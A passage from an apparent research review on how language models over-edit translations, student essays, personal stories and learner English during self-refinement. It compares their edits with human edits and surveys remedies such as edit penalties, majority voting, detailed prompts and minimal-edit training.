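In every case, the model-edited drafts are more literal on average than the human drafts and less literal than the model's own translations. They moved between 24% and 64% of the way toward the model's level. This fits the projection account, which predicts that a revision will land between the draft and the refiner's own phrasing. Human editing made the drafts less literal, moving them from 0.582 to 0.576.

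In the same experiment, however, most models made the translation freer in more segments than they made it more literal. Qwen3-32B lowered the index in 56% of the segments it changed and raised it in 35%. The average could still rise if the increases were larger than the decreases, or if the quality filter removed different segments from the two sets. The published figures do not show which happened.

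It is also unclear which phrasing counts as a model's own. When the researchers asked the models for up to five versions of each translation, the wording grew freer with each version. The Gemma models' fifth versions averaged between 0.525 and 0.535, far below the human drafts, though these averages cover fewer segments because the models often stopped before the fifth version. This agrees with the probability scores for DeepSeek-V3, whose refinements became more probable as ordinary prose but less probable as translations. If a model's preferred wording is what it writes after revision, a pull toward that wording should have made the human drafts freer on average.

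The share of edits that barely affected literality is easier to interpret. Such edits made up 27% of people's edits, 9% of Qwen3-32B's and 15% of Gemma 4 31B's. People probably made more small corrections, such as changing a punctuation mark or a word ending.

### Did the models improve the human drafts?

Only Gemma 4 31B improved on the human drafts, with an average quality score of 2.76 against 3.02 (lower is better). Its own translations scored 3.32, so merely pulling the drafts toward its own level should have made them slightly worse. Gemma 4 31B therefore seems to have corrected some errors.

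The gain was uneven, with the French drafts improving from 3.66 to 2.39 and the Estonian ones worsening from 2.98 to 3.67. MetricX-24 is a model and may give better scores to certain kinds of wording. But it compared each text with the post-editors' final version, which should have helped the human drafts, since many were identical to that version. The researchers did not score the human post-edits separately, so the result does not show whether Gemma 4 31B edited better than people.

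The weaker models did surprisingly little damage, given how many segments they changed. Qwen3-8B's own translations were far worse than the human drafts, but its edits lowered the drafts' average quality by only about a tenth of that gap. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-14B did much more harm to DeepSeek-V3's drafts, even though it is larger than Qwen3-8B. Most of Qwen3-8B's edits were probably small or harmless, but the difference could also come from the two studies' prompts, texts or quality measures.

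Kim and Kim had three professional translators rank five Korean versions of 886 segments by quality, with 1 as the best rank. GPT-4o-mini's edits averaged 2.22 when the model was given the whole document and 2.39 when it was given one segment at a time. Human post-edits averaged 2.58, and the human reference translation averaged 3.32. The translators preferred the model's document-based edits to the human post-edits by 0.36, which exceeds the study's threshold of 0.19 for a significant difference.

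However, the human editors probably worked from different drafts than GPT-4o-mini did. In this collection of texts, people post-edited human translations, and turning Kim and Kim's machine drafts into the human post-edits would take about 75 edits per 100 words. The ranking shows that GPT-4o-mini could turn a machine draft into a text that professionals liked at least as much as an edited human translation, but not how either editor would have handled the other's draft.

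Kim and Kim describe most of the models' edits as paraphrase, mainly because the edits changed the words far more than they changed scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. But they found that COMET gave high scores to edited texts containing invented sentences, so it can't reliably show whether an edit preserved the meaning. One of their examples of a change in style is arguably a correction. For "What did you plan on using this time?", the segment-based edit uses the Korean verb for "do" instead of "use". The document-based edit has the right verb and a more casual tone.

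### Models that edit less than people

Models sometimes edit translations less than people do. In *LangMark*, all eight models made fewer edits than the linguists. A translation system trained on texts from Smartsheet, a software company, had produced the drafts from the company's marketing material. The prompt included a statement that a draft might need no changes, along with 20 similar source segments and the linguists' final translations of them.

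The linguists sometimes edited heavily, with HTER scores ranging from 14 in Portuguese to 31 in German and 45 in Russian. The score for Japanese, 74, is hard to compare because Japanese does not put spaces between words. Unlike the models, the linguists had glossaries and lists of terms to leave untranslated, so some of their extra edits applied rules that the models could at best infer from examples. GPT-4o apparently inferred such a rule in one Italian segment, where it replaced *pannelli di controllo* ("control panels") with *dashboard*. Both are acceptable Italian, so an observer who didn't know the company's terminology might think the change needless.

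### Prompt, examples or kind of text?

The 20 examples probably don't explain why the models edited so little. The researchers also tested the models without examples and scored how closely each result matched the linguists' version, though they did not publish the number of edits. In Spanish, Qwen2.5-72B's edited text and the unedited draft both scored 86.07 out of 100. In German, they scored 81.08 and 81.29. Heavy rewriting would almost certainly have lowered the edited text's scores, so this model must have edited lightly even without examples.

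Examples helped some models choose better edits. GPT-4o's edits brought the draft closer to the linguists' version in four of the seven languages without examples and in six with them. But examples moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results further from the linguists' version in six languages. Evidently, a model given expert translations of similar sentences can still choose the wrong changes for a draft.

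Models can rewrite a draft heavily even when they have permission to leave it alone. The prompt for the human drafts in 54 languages included the words "if necessary", but the models still changed almost everything. A more explicit instruction may work better, since GPT-5.5 changed only about 6% of each abstract in the first round when Wu and colleagues told it to leave optimal sentences alone. The amount of text a model edits at once also matters. DeepSeek-V3 changed far less when it refined whole documents than when it refined single sentences.

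The kind of text probably explains much of this. The marketing segments averaged about 16 tokens, and some were single words, such as the button label "Unpin". The drafts already used much of the company's terminology. A story or a news paragraph can be worded in many more acceptable ways. The kind of text also affected human editing in the Sinhala data, where people edited literature three times as heavily as news.

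Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers counted. An editor who changes one word in every segment alters 100% of the segments but may make fewer edits than a linguist who rewrites half of them. The counting method cannot explain the whole difference, because GPT-4o left many of the marketing segments unchanged, including some that the linguists corrected.

To separate these causes, researchers could give professional editors and models the same drafts, instructions and glossaries, then vary one of them at a time. Annotators could mark the errors in each draft beforehand. If the models still changed more correct text than the professionals when both had the same materials, neither looser instructions nor missing terminology could explain the difference.

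## What happens when a model edits prose written by people?

Any pull toward probable wording should be easier to see when a model edits human drafts than when it edits its own. People choose their words without regard to a model's probabilities, so their prose is usually further from what the model would write, though the model could still produce it because models learn from human writing.

Even a model that only corrected errors in human drafts might change them all in the same direction, toward correct grammar. As with translations, the most informative edits are therefore those to features that are not errors, such as a contraction, an "I" or a British spelling.

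### The essay experiment

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares models' revisions of essays with the writers' own revisions of the same essays. The essays come from a collection described in *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022). Its 86 writers, mostly university students, each wrote an opinion essay for or against self-driving cars and revised it after an expert sent them personal feedback. The essays grew from 516 to 568 words on average.

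Abdulhai and colleagues date the essays to 2021. The essays are probably a little older, because Afrin, Kashefi and colleagues reported on the same 86 writers in *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (May 2021). Either way, the writers could not have used ChatGPT.

GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku received the first drafts and the experts' feedback, with one of five instructions:

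- The general prompt asks the model to revise the essay.
- The "minimal" prompt asks it to rewrite the essay and "keep to a similar word count".
- The grammar prompt asks it to revise the essay for grammar.
- The completion prompt presents the draft as a first paragraph and asks for the rest.
- The expansion prompt asks for more detail and depth.

Completion and expansion require new text, so they provide little evidence about refinement. The "minimal" prompt has a misleading name. Abdulhai and colleagues describe it as allowing only necessary corrections, but the wording in their appendix contains no instruction to limit changes.

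### How much the essays changed

One of their measures compares word frequencies. If $P$ gives the share of each word in the draft and $Q$ its share in the revision, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The divergence is 0 when both texts use the same words equally often. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when they have no words in common. Changing "Cars are safe now" to "Vehicles are safe now" replaces one word in four and gives a divergence of 0.25. The measure ignores word order, so a revision that only rearranges sentences scores 0.

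The human writers' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With the general prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku's revisions averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini's reached nearly three times the human level, with many essays above 0.7.

These scores are hard to translate into a share of words because the charts label them as distances, which may mean that they are square roots of the divergence. If they are, and if every replaced word gives way to a new one, a score of 0.25 would mean that about 6% of the words changed rather than 25%, and 0.476 would mean 23% rather than 48%. Under either interpretation, the models changed far more than the authors did.

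The models also changed the kinds of words in the essays:

| Part of speech | Authors' revisions | Models, general prompt | Models, "minimal" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | changed by less than 5% | down 40–60% | down 31–56% |
| Adjectives | changed by less than 5% | up 57–90% | up 40–87% |

Pronouns are rarely errors, so correcting mistakes can't explain why a third to a half of them disappeared. The prompt didn't include a request for minimal edits, so these figures don't show that models ignore such requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced more vocabulary with the "minimal" prompt than with the general one (0.570 against 0.476), perhaps because the "minimal" prompt used the word "rewrite" instead of "revise".

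### Did the essays move in the same direction?

The second measure uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Abdulhai and colleagues computed an embedding for each draft and revision, reduced the lists to the two dimensions along which the texts differed most, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision.

The authors' arrows are short and point in many directions. The models' arrows are longer, and nearly all point the same way, into a region of the chart that contains no human essay. The direction was similar for all three models, which fits the earlier evidence that a refiner shares some of its preferred phrasing with many other models.

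Projection predicts this shared direction, but the chart may exaggerate it. If the researchers fitted the two dimensions to human and model texts together, the largest difference among the texts may have been between people and models. All the essays were also about self-driving cars, so a chart of essays on mixed topics might look less orderly.

The feedback complicates the comparison of sizes. According to Afrin and colleagues, it concerned argument quality and essay structure, so a model had to change content to follow it. The grammar prompt alone shifted the essays' embeddings by only 0.010 to 0.013 on average. Adding feedback roughly tripled the shift, to 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Much of the apparent failure to stick to grammar may come from the models trying to follow two conflicting requests.

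Feedback is a poor explanation for the shared direction, though. The authors had the same comments and moved their essays in different directions.

Embeddings also mix style with meaning, so a long arrow could represent a new argument or the same argument in more formal words. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models changed what the writers meant, and some of their examples support this. One student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to revise for grammar, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The original reasoning was sound, and the edit made it contradictory. But a few examples cannot show how often this happens.

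Another weakness of the comparison is that the people were revising their own work. An author has more reason to keep a favourite phrase than an outside editor does, so some of the gap between the models and the people may exist because the models were editing someone else's writing. It would be fairer to compare the models with professional editors working on the same 86 drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues also did not measure which revisions were better, so some of the models' additional rewriting may have been worthwhile.

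### Personal stories

The essay experiment used small, inexpensive models, whereas Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested three of the leading models of early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 300 true personal stories. The stories averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of speech. The models received no feedback, and each prompt gave one of three instructions: improve the story while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", or just rewrite it.

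Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style before and after editing. With the first prompt, all three models moved all 13 in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67% and a standard measure of vocabulary diversity by 53%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

Models often mix corrections with stylistic changes when they edit. In a story about a breakup, GPT-5.4 corrected "reoccurring" to "recurring" and split a run-on sentence. It also changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying", though the original was correct and the new version is stiffer.

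The instruction to preserve the author's voice only partly helped. Van Nuenen expressed each change as an effect size (the average change divided by the standard deviation), for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The average across features and models was 1.11 with the first prompt, 1.16 with the plain request to rewrite and 0.76 with the request to preserve the voice. That last request almost eliminated the loss of contractions but hardly reduced the loss of first-person pronouns. Given the same request, Claude added the line "Something inside me shifted" to one story.

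If models pull texts toward a particular style, they should change a text more when it starts further from that style. The recollections, which were already fairly formal, changed less than the Reddit posts and the transcripts. But correcting errors would produce the same pattern if the informal texts contained more mistakes.

A stronger sign of a pull toward the model's own phrasing would be a feature that becomes less frequent where it is common and more frequent where it is rare. Van Nuenen sees this pattern in contractions, which GPT-5.4 removed from the transcripts and added to the recollections. But the supplementary tables show that GPT-5.4 also added contractions to the Reddit posts, which already had the most, so contractions don't fit the pattern well.

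### Do the stories become more probable?

Van Nuenen also used GPT-2, a small early model, to measure the stories' perplexity. The originals averaged 22.8, and all three models' edited versions averaged lower. The table shows the results for the first prompt, with the drop in perplexity converted to an approximate rise in log-probability per token.

| Refiner | Average effect on style | Perplexity after rewriting | Rise in log-probability per token | Rewrites matched to their originals |
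|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 17.7 | 0.25 | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 21.8 | 0.04 | 1.0% |

When DeepSeek-V3 refined its own translations, its target-text score rose by only 0.057. Two of the three models exceeded this, GPT-5.4 by a wide margin, as would be expected if the pull toward a model's own phrasing is easier to see in human drafts. The comparison is rough because the texts, tasks and scoring models all differ.

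The differences among the three models are harder to explain. GPT-5.4 changed the style least but made the stories much more predictable, while Gemini changed it most and barely made them more predictable. If all the rewriting served to raise probability, larger changes in style should have come with larger increases in predictability.

GPT-2 may be the wrong model for this measurement, because Gemini increased the variety of vocabulary more than the others did, and a small model from 2019 likely assigns low probability to rare words even where Gemini itself would not. A proper test of projection needs the probabilities that each refiner assigns to the draft and to its own revision, which van Nuenen did not have. As with the target-text score, some of the change may also come from repair.

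The last column of the table comes from trying to identify each rewrite's source by picking the original with the most similar style. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time, and the method did little better for Claude and Gemini. A shift in a common direction explains these results better than a collapse into one style, since Claude's rewrites were only 9% less spread out in style than the originals. For example, if a model made every story more formal by the same amount, the stories would still differ from each other as much as before, but each rewrite would most resemble some other, more formal original.

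Van Nuenen concludes that the models mostly preserved content, because the embeddings of originals and rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for unrelated stories. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model to argue that meaning had changed. The two experiments used different prompts and had no common standard of comparison, so both conclusions may be right. But similarity scores could stay high if a model swapped "perks" and "cons", or drop without any change in the writer's opinion.

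### Traces of a native language

People who write in a second language often carry over habits from their first, which a classifier can use to guess their first language. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, measured how much of this evidence survives rewriting. They collected 1,200 abstracts of papers on language processing, 150 each from American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors. They inferred these groups from the authors' names and workplaces, so some labels are probably wrong.

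They trained two classifiers on other abstracts, then had GPT-4o, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B rewrite the 1,200 abstracts. They used three prompts: one to proofread, one to correct grammar, spelling and phrasing, and one to rewrite to the standard of a high-quality publication. No model both rewrote an abstract and classified it.

The classifiers' F1 scores on abstracts from 2015 or earlier fell from about 0.72 before rewriting to 0.37–0.57 afterwards. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025, some of which a language model had probably already processed, the scores fell from about 0.6 to 0.34–0.41.

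Some of the lost traces may have been errors, such as a missing "the", though most of the papers had passed peer review. The British abstracts are a better test, because British usage is not a mistake. One classifier recognised 28 of the 50 older British abstracts before GPT-4o rewrote them and only about 6 afterwards.

Utami and Sasano's results are good evidence that rewriting removes an author's habits, but weaker evidence for their suggestion that it pulls text toward American English. In the older abstracts, the same classifier's "American" labels rose from about 58 of 400 to about 114 after GPT-4o's rewriting. But its "Korean" labels also rose, from about 47 to about 86, and the second classifier assigned "Korean" even more often than "American". GPT-4o presumably does not write like a Korean researcher, so it is more likely that the classifiers default to these two labels when the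 text contains few other clues.

Utami and Sasano published only averages over the three prompts, so it is also unclear how much proofreading alone would remove. They trained their classifiers on unaltered abstracts, so a classifier trained on rewritten ones might still find differences, as happened with paraphrased answers from chat models.

### When people edit a model's draft

Human editors leave much of a draft's style in place too, even when they are trying to replace it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini until the text reflected their personal style. The tasks, such as wedding vows and apology letters, were ones where style matters. Participants supplied the details for each draft and also wrote other pieces without help.

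The researchers compared the texts using an embedding model designed to recognise authors by their style. On tasks where participants considered style most important, editing raised the drafts' average similarity to the participants' own unassisted writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered their similarity to text by o4-mini from about 0.73 to 0.69. The edited drafts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own.

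The edited texts resembled the editor's own writing more than other participants' writing, which suggests that the changes reflected personal style and not just a general human style. People replaced "cozy" with "comfortable" and "assistance" with "help". Their edited texts had five times as many contractions as the model's drafts, whereas the models had reduced contractions in the personal stories. Yet people removed only 23% of the drafts' 254 em dashes and rarely changed words such as "understanding" and "guiding", which were common in the drafts but almost absent from their own writing.

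The measurements may understate what the participants achieved. Only two short texts represented each person's style, both written for different tasks from the edited texts, and the vows were not for a real wedding.

People who were told to impose their style on someone else's text also produced revisions that fell between the draft and their own style, so this pattern is not unique to language models. The question about models is why they move a text toward a different style when asked only to improve it, and even when asked to preserve the author's voice.

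Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study did not seem to notice how much of the model's style remained. They rated their edited drafts just as representative of their personal style as the pieces they had written alone. An author's approval of a model's revision may likewise be poor evidence that it kept the author's style.

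## When does refinement correct errors, and can it be limited to that?

Needless edits are hard to count in prose because people disagree about what needs changing. In mathematics and programming, an answer is usually right or wrong, so researchers can count how many mistakes a revision fixes and how many it introduces. Grammar correction falls in between because taste still plays a part, but annotators have marked which changes a text needs.

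### Fixing wrong answers and keeping right ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe repeated self-correction with two probabilities. The confidence level, $CL$, is the chance that a model keeps a right answer when it revises. The critique score, $CS$, is the chance that it turns a wrong answer into a right one. If $Acc_t$ is the share of right answers after round $t$, then

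$$Acc_t = CL \cdot Acc_{t-1} + CS\,(1 - Acc_{t-1})$$

Accuracy stops changing when a round fixes as many answers as it spoils. Setting $Acc_t = Acc_{t-1} = Upp$ gives this limit:

$$Upp = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the same equation at the limit gives

$$Upp - Acc_t = \alpha\,(Upp - Acc_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha = CL - CS$$

Each round therefore multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by $\alpha$, and after $t$ rounds

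$$Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t\,(Upp - Acc_0)$$

Suppose a model keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones in each round. Then $\alpha$ is 0.80 and the limit is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. If it starts with 60 right answers out of 100, it keeps 57 of them and fixes 6 of the other 40, so accuracy rises to 63%. After five rounds it is about 70%. But if a model with the same two probabilities started at 90%, its accuracy would fall to 87% after one round and keep falling toward 75%.

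Refinement is more likely to do harm when the first answers are mostly right. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect. At 90% accuracy there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so for refinement to raise accuracy, the chance of fixing a wrong answer has to be more than nine times the chance of spoiling a right one.

Yang and colleagues estimated the two probabilities from a single round, then compared the predicted curve with five rounds of actual revision. They used eight models, most of them small, and eight sets of questions, but ran only some of the 64 combinations. The predicted and actual curves match closely in their charts, but the researchers report no measure of the error. When they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy always approached the same limit.

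The formula also describes how a bad prompt lowers accuracy. When Llama3-8B was asked "Are you sure?", its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from round to round and levelled off below its starting point. The question implies that something is wrong, so the model abandons more of its right answers. Asking a model to improve a good paragraph may have a similar effect.

### Where the formula breaks down

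The formula assumes that the chance of fixing a wrong answer stays the same in every round. This assumption fails if some mistakes are much easier to fix than others. For example, if a model fixes half of its mistakes in the first round and can never fix the rest, its $CS$ in that round is 0.5. The formula then predicts steady progress, but the model fixes no more mistakes in later rounds.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected about 20% of its mistakes in the first round and hardly any in later rounds. If it had kept correcting 20% of the remaining mistakes each round, it would have corrected 49% after three rounds. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, corrected 68%. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper suggests that a model can catch calculation errors by checking its work but rarely detects that it has set up the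 problem wrongly.

Translation does not follow the formula either. When Qwen2.5-14B refined both its own drafts and DeepSeek-V3's, 52% of the quality gap between the two sets remained after the first round. If every round had multiplied the gap by 0.52, 14% would have remained after three rounds, but 45% did. The refiner did most of its rewriting in the first round and little after that, whereas in the formula each round is a fresh attempt.

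### Training and test results

Training can change both probabilities. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for good results. One, SCoRe (2024), trains a model over several turns of answering and revising, and another, S²R (2025), trains checking and correcting separately. The review concludes that such training works because the model gets feedback on whether its answer was right. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to judge its own answers also improved the answers.

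A trained model can also earn the reward by getting the first answer right and never changing it, so higher accuracy after revision does not prove that the model corrects better. Training is harder for prose, which has nothing as clear as a right answer to reward. If the reward came from a judge that prefers model-written text, training could strengthen the pull toward the model's phrasing.

Test results help by protecting right answers. If the loop stops as soon as an answer is correct, $CL$ is 1 and the formula becomes

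$$Acc_t = 1 - (1 - CS)^t\,(1 - Acc_0)$$

With $CS$ still at 0.15, a model that starts at 60% accuracy reaches 82% after five rounds instead of 70%, and its limit is 100%. Yang and colleagues simulated this case by using the answer key to decide when to stop, and Llama3-8B's accuracy rose well above its unaided limit.

Ordinary software tests are less reliable than an answer key, because a faulty program can pass them. Suppose each revision of a failing program has a 15% chance of being correct and a 3% chance of being wrong but passing. Revision stops once a program passes, so five in six of the programs that pass are correct. That is still far better than letting a model decide when to stop if it can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

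Finding the error matters even without an outside test. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), a self-correction system for reasoning problems, removing the part that detects and classifies errors lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. Using generic instructions instead of ones tailored to the type of error lowered it by 5.6 points.

### Minimal edits and fluency edits

Grammar correction researchers score two tasks separately. *Minimal-edit* correction changes only what is needed to make a text grammatical. *Fluency-edit* correction may also rephrase sentences so that they sound native. If the repair account is right and self-refinement corrects errors, a model that refines its text should do well on the minimal-edit task.

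The usual score for minimal edits combines precision, $P$, the share of a system's edits that match the annotators' corrections, with recall, $R$, the share of the annotators' corrections that the system makes:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

Suppose a text needs 100 corrections. A cautious system makes 50 edits, 40 of them right, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. A heavy-handed system makes 200 edits, 80 of them right, so its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. A score that weights precision and recall equally would be the same for both, but $F_{0.5}$, which favors precision, is 67 for the cautious system and 44 for the other, on a scale of 0 to 100.

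*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) explains that the standard tests use essays by people learning English, for whom a wrong correction is worse than a missed one. A learner who sees a correct sentence rewritten may conclude that the original was wrong.

Low precision does not always mean needless editing, because annotators miss errors too. Staruch and colleagues found this by accident when they asked Llama 3 70B to fix only the spacing in essays that people had already corrected. In one collection, it changed the wording or punctuation of 6.5% of the sentences. An annotator judged 81% of these changes necessary, 3% optional and 13% wrong.

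### Training a model to leave text alone

Older correction systems did better when researchers removed correct sentences from the training data, because those systems edited too little. Staruch and colleagues instead trained Google's Gemma 2 first on sentences with errors and then only on correct sentences, which it had to return unchanged. They used a low learning rate in the second stage, which limits how far each example shifts the model.

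With a higher rate in this last stage, the model made fewer edits, and a larger share of them were right. Raising the rate from 1 to 3 ten-millionths increased precision from 65.9% to 73.6% and lowered recall from 58.2% to 48.7%. Per 100 errors in the text, right edits fell by 16%, from 58 to 49, while other edits fell by 42%, from 30 to 17.

Every example in the last stage was a correct sentence, so that stage could not teach the model which edits to drop. The model must already have preferred the needed edits more strongly than the unneeded ones. The simple formula for a pull toward probable wording also predicts this, because raising the penalty on changes stops stylistic edits before grammatical ones. Success at minimal grammar correction therefore fits both accounts. Staruch and colleagues say over-editing arises because language models learn by maximising the probability of the next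 token.

### Removing needless edits afterwards

Another approach is to let a model edit freely and then discard the edits it should not have made. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, told GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it could. They then trained a smaller model, T5, to write a final version from the original sentence and the overcorrected one. Half of T5's training targets were the annotators' corrections. The other half were the original sentences with only those GPT-3.5 edits that matched the annotators'.

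For every 100 errors, GPT-3.5 made about 69 correct edits and 64 other edits. After T5's pass, there were 68 correct edits and 19 others. Some of the 68 may be T5's own, since it also learned to correct errors that GPT-3.5 had missed. Either way, a model trained on human corrections can separate most needless edits from needed ones.

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, used a method that requires no training. They had a model correct each sentence eight times with some randomness, split the results into individual edits, and kept only those that appeared in at least a set number of versions. They reason that a missing article has one obvious correction, while a stylistic rewrite can take many forms and so seldom recurs exactly.

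One of their examples contains "when the semester start". Llama-3.1-8B corrected "start" to "starts", but also contracted "can not" and changed "travelling" to the American "traveling". Both needless edits survived when the threshold was four votes out of eight, but only "starts" survived when it was seven. So some stylistic preferences recur in at least half of the versions, though less reliably than a real correction.

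Precision tended to rise with the number of votes. The vote count is a more useful signal than the token probabilities Wijesiri and colleagues recorded, which were about the same for correct and unnecessary edits, though the models and tasks differ. Voting worked best on texts with few errors. On website text, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's $F_{0.5}$ from 22.9 to 36.9, partly by removing irrelevant remarks the model had added. On German learner texts, which need nearly three word changes per sentence, it lowered the scores of all three models tested because it discarded too many needed corrections.

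### Instructions and the amount of text

The models in these experiments are fairly small or old. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested whether a good enough prompt can limit recent models to necessary edits. A plain request to fix all grammar and spelling errors produced many needless edits. Adding an instruction to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase raised $F_{0.5}$ for six of the seven models and left Claude Opus 4.6 about the same. It also lowered recall by 6 to 22 points.

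They then gave the models eight worked examples and a list of 25 types of error, and told them that any other change was off-task. The list helped only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 revised the prompts under a researcher's supervision, keeping a change only if it raised the score on practice data. The revised prompt for Gemini describes in plain language what to fix and what to leave unchanged.

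Raising the number of sentences per request from 1 to 120 also increased the share left unchanged, from 34% to 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 44% to 81% for Qwen3-8B. Annotators found only about a third of the sentences free of errors. At 120 sentences per request, sentences that had errors but were left unchanged therefore made up at least 18% of the total for Gemini and at least 48% for Qwen3-8B. The three strongest models scored best with 15 sentences per request, though their scores changed little with batch size.

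DeepSeek-V3 likewise rewrote far less when it refined whole documents. A request about a single sentence may invite a change to it, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because batch size still had an effect when Karpo and Chernodub's prompt explicitly discouraged unneeded changes. They suggest that a model's attention spreads more thinly over longer inputs, so it detects only the clearest errors, but they did not test this.

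The table compares the four methods on the BEA-2019 test. Each cell gives precision, recall and $F_{0.5}$. Gemini's recall figures are estimates based on its precision and $F_{0.5}$.

| Method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on minimal edits | Gemma 2 27B | – | 82.3 / 67.0 / 78.7 |
| Filtering overcorrection | GPT-3.5, then T5 | 51.9 / 69.4 / 54.6 | 78.0 / 67.8 / 75.7 |
| Voting on single edits | Qwen3-8B | 54.8 / 62.9 / 56.3 | 73.8 / 53.7 / 68.7 |
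| Detailed prompt, 15 sentences at a time | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3 / 74 / 56.5 | 82.3 / 66 / 78.3 |

With the plain prompt, nearly half of Gemini's edits did not match the annotators' corrections. With the detailed prompt and the text sent in batches, fewer than one in five failed to match, the same as for the model that Staruch and colleagues trained for the task. Both tests used the same Gemini model, so much of its over-editing came from the instructions and the way it received the text.

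Some of the gain may come from matching the annotators' habits rather than from restraint. The prompt revisions included rules about where to put commas, and Karpo and Chernodub chose the revisions using practice essays similar to those in the test. With the same prompt, Gemini scored 67.1 on an older test, CoNLL-2014. The prompts also don't work well for every model. With Gemini's version, Qwen3-8B made so few edits that it corrected only 7% of the errors in the practice essays.

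### A penalty on changing a translation

Wijesiri and colleagues applied a penalty on changes directly while their trained models were revising translations. At each step, the program checks whether a possible next token occurs near the same place in the draft. If it doesn't, the program reduces its probability:

$$\hat p(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{-\lambda d(w)}$$

Here $d(w)$ is 0 for a token from that part of the draft and 1 for any other. With $\lambda = 2$, a new token keeps about 14% of its weight. If the model gives a new word a probability of 0.80 and the draft's word 0.15, the penalty reduces the new word's weight to 0.11, so the draft's word stays. A new word at 0.95 against 0.04 would still replace the draft's word, because its reduced weight is 0.13. A very large $\lambda$ forces the model to copy the draft.

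The table shows how many edits per 100 words separate each text from the human post-edit, so lower is better. Gemma 3 1B is the refiner except where the table names NLLB-600M, a translation model.

| Drafts | Unedited | Revised, no penalty | Revised, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala literature | 25.0 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| Sinhala literature (NLLB-600M) | 25.0 | 30.8 | 29.6 |
| Poor Sinhala drafts | 59.2 | 56.9 | 55.2 |
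| Marathi | 22.9 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| Tamil news | 20.6 | 21.8 | 20.7 |

For the poor Sinhala drafts and for Marathi, revision already improved the text, and a moderate penalty improved it further. For Tamil news and Sinhala literature, the penalty only reversed the harm from revision by bringing Gemma's output back to the draft. Even with the penalty, NLLB-600M's literary revisions were still worse than no revision. For Sinhala news, no penalty worked best.

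The pattern may come from inconsistent corrections, which Wijesiri and colleagues suspect in the literary Sinhala data. Draft quality does not explain it, since the Marathi drafts were about as close to the human version as the literary Sinhala ones. The figures are imperfect because the comparison counts a good paraphrase as an error if the human editor worded it differently.

A penalty on changes should work less well for mistranslations than for grammar, because a refiner that responds mostly to English phrasing will leave a fluent mistranslation unchanged however the penalty is set. To fix such an error, the refiner needs the error's location.

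### Marking the errors first

The correction task at WMT 2025 tested whether such information helps. WMT (2025) supplied a source text, a machine translation, a quality score and marked error spans, and asked for a corrected translation with as few changes as possible. The organisers ranked systems by their improvement on COMET, in a version that scores a translation without a human reference. They also calculated the gain per edit:

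$$\text{gain-to-edit ratio} = \frac{\Delta\text{COMET}}{\text{TER}(\text{draft}, \text{revision})}$$

TER is the edit rate between the two texts. If one system raises the COMET score by 4 points with 20 edits per 100 words and another raises it by 3 points with 5 edits per 100 words, the second has a smaller total gain but gains three times as much per edit.

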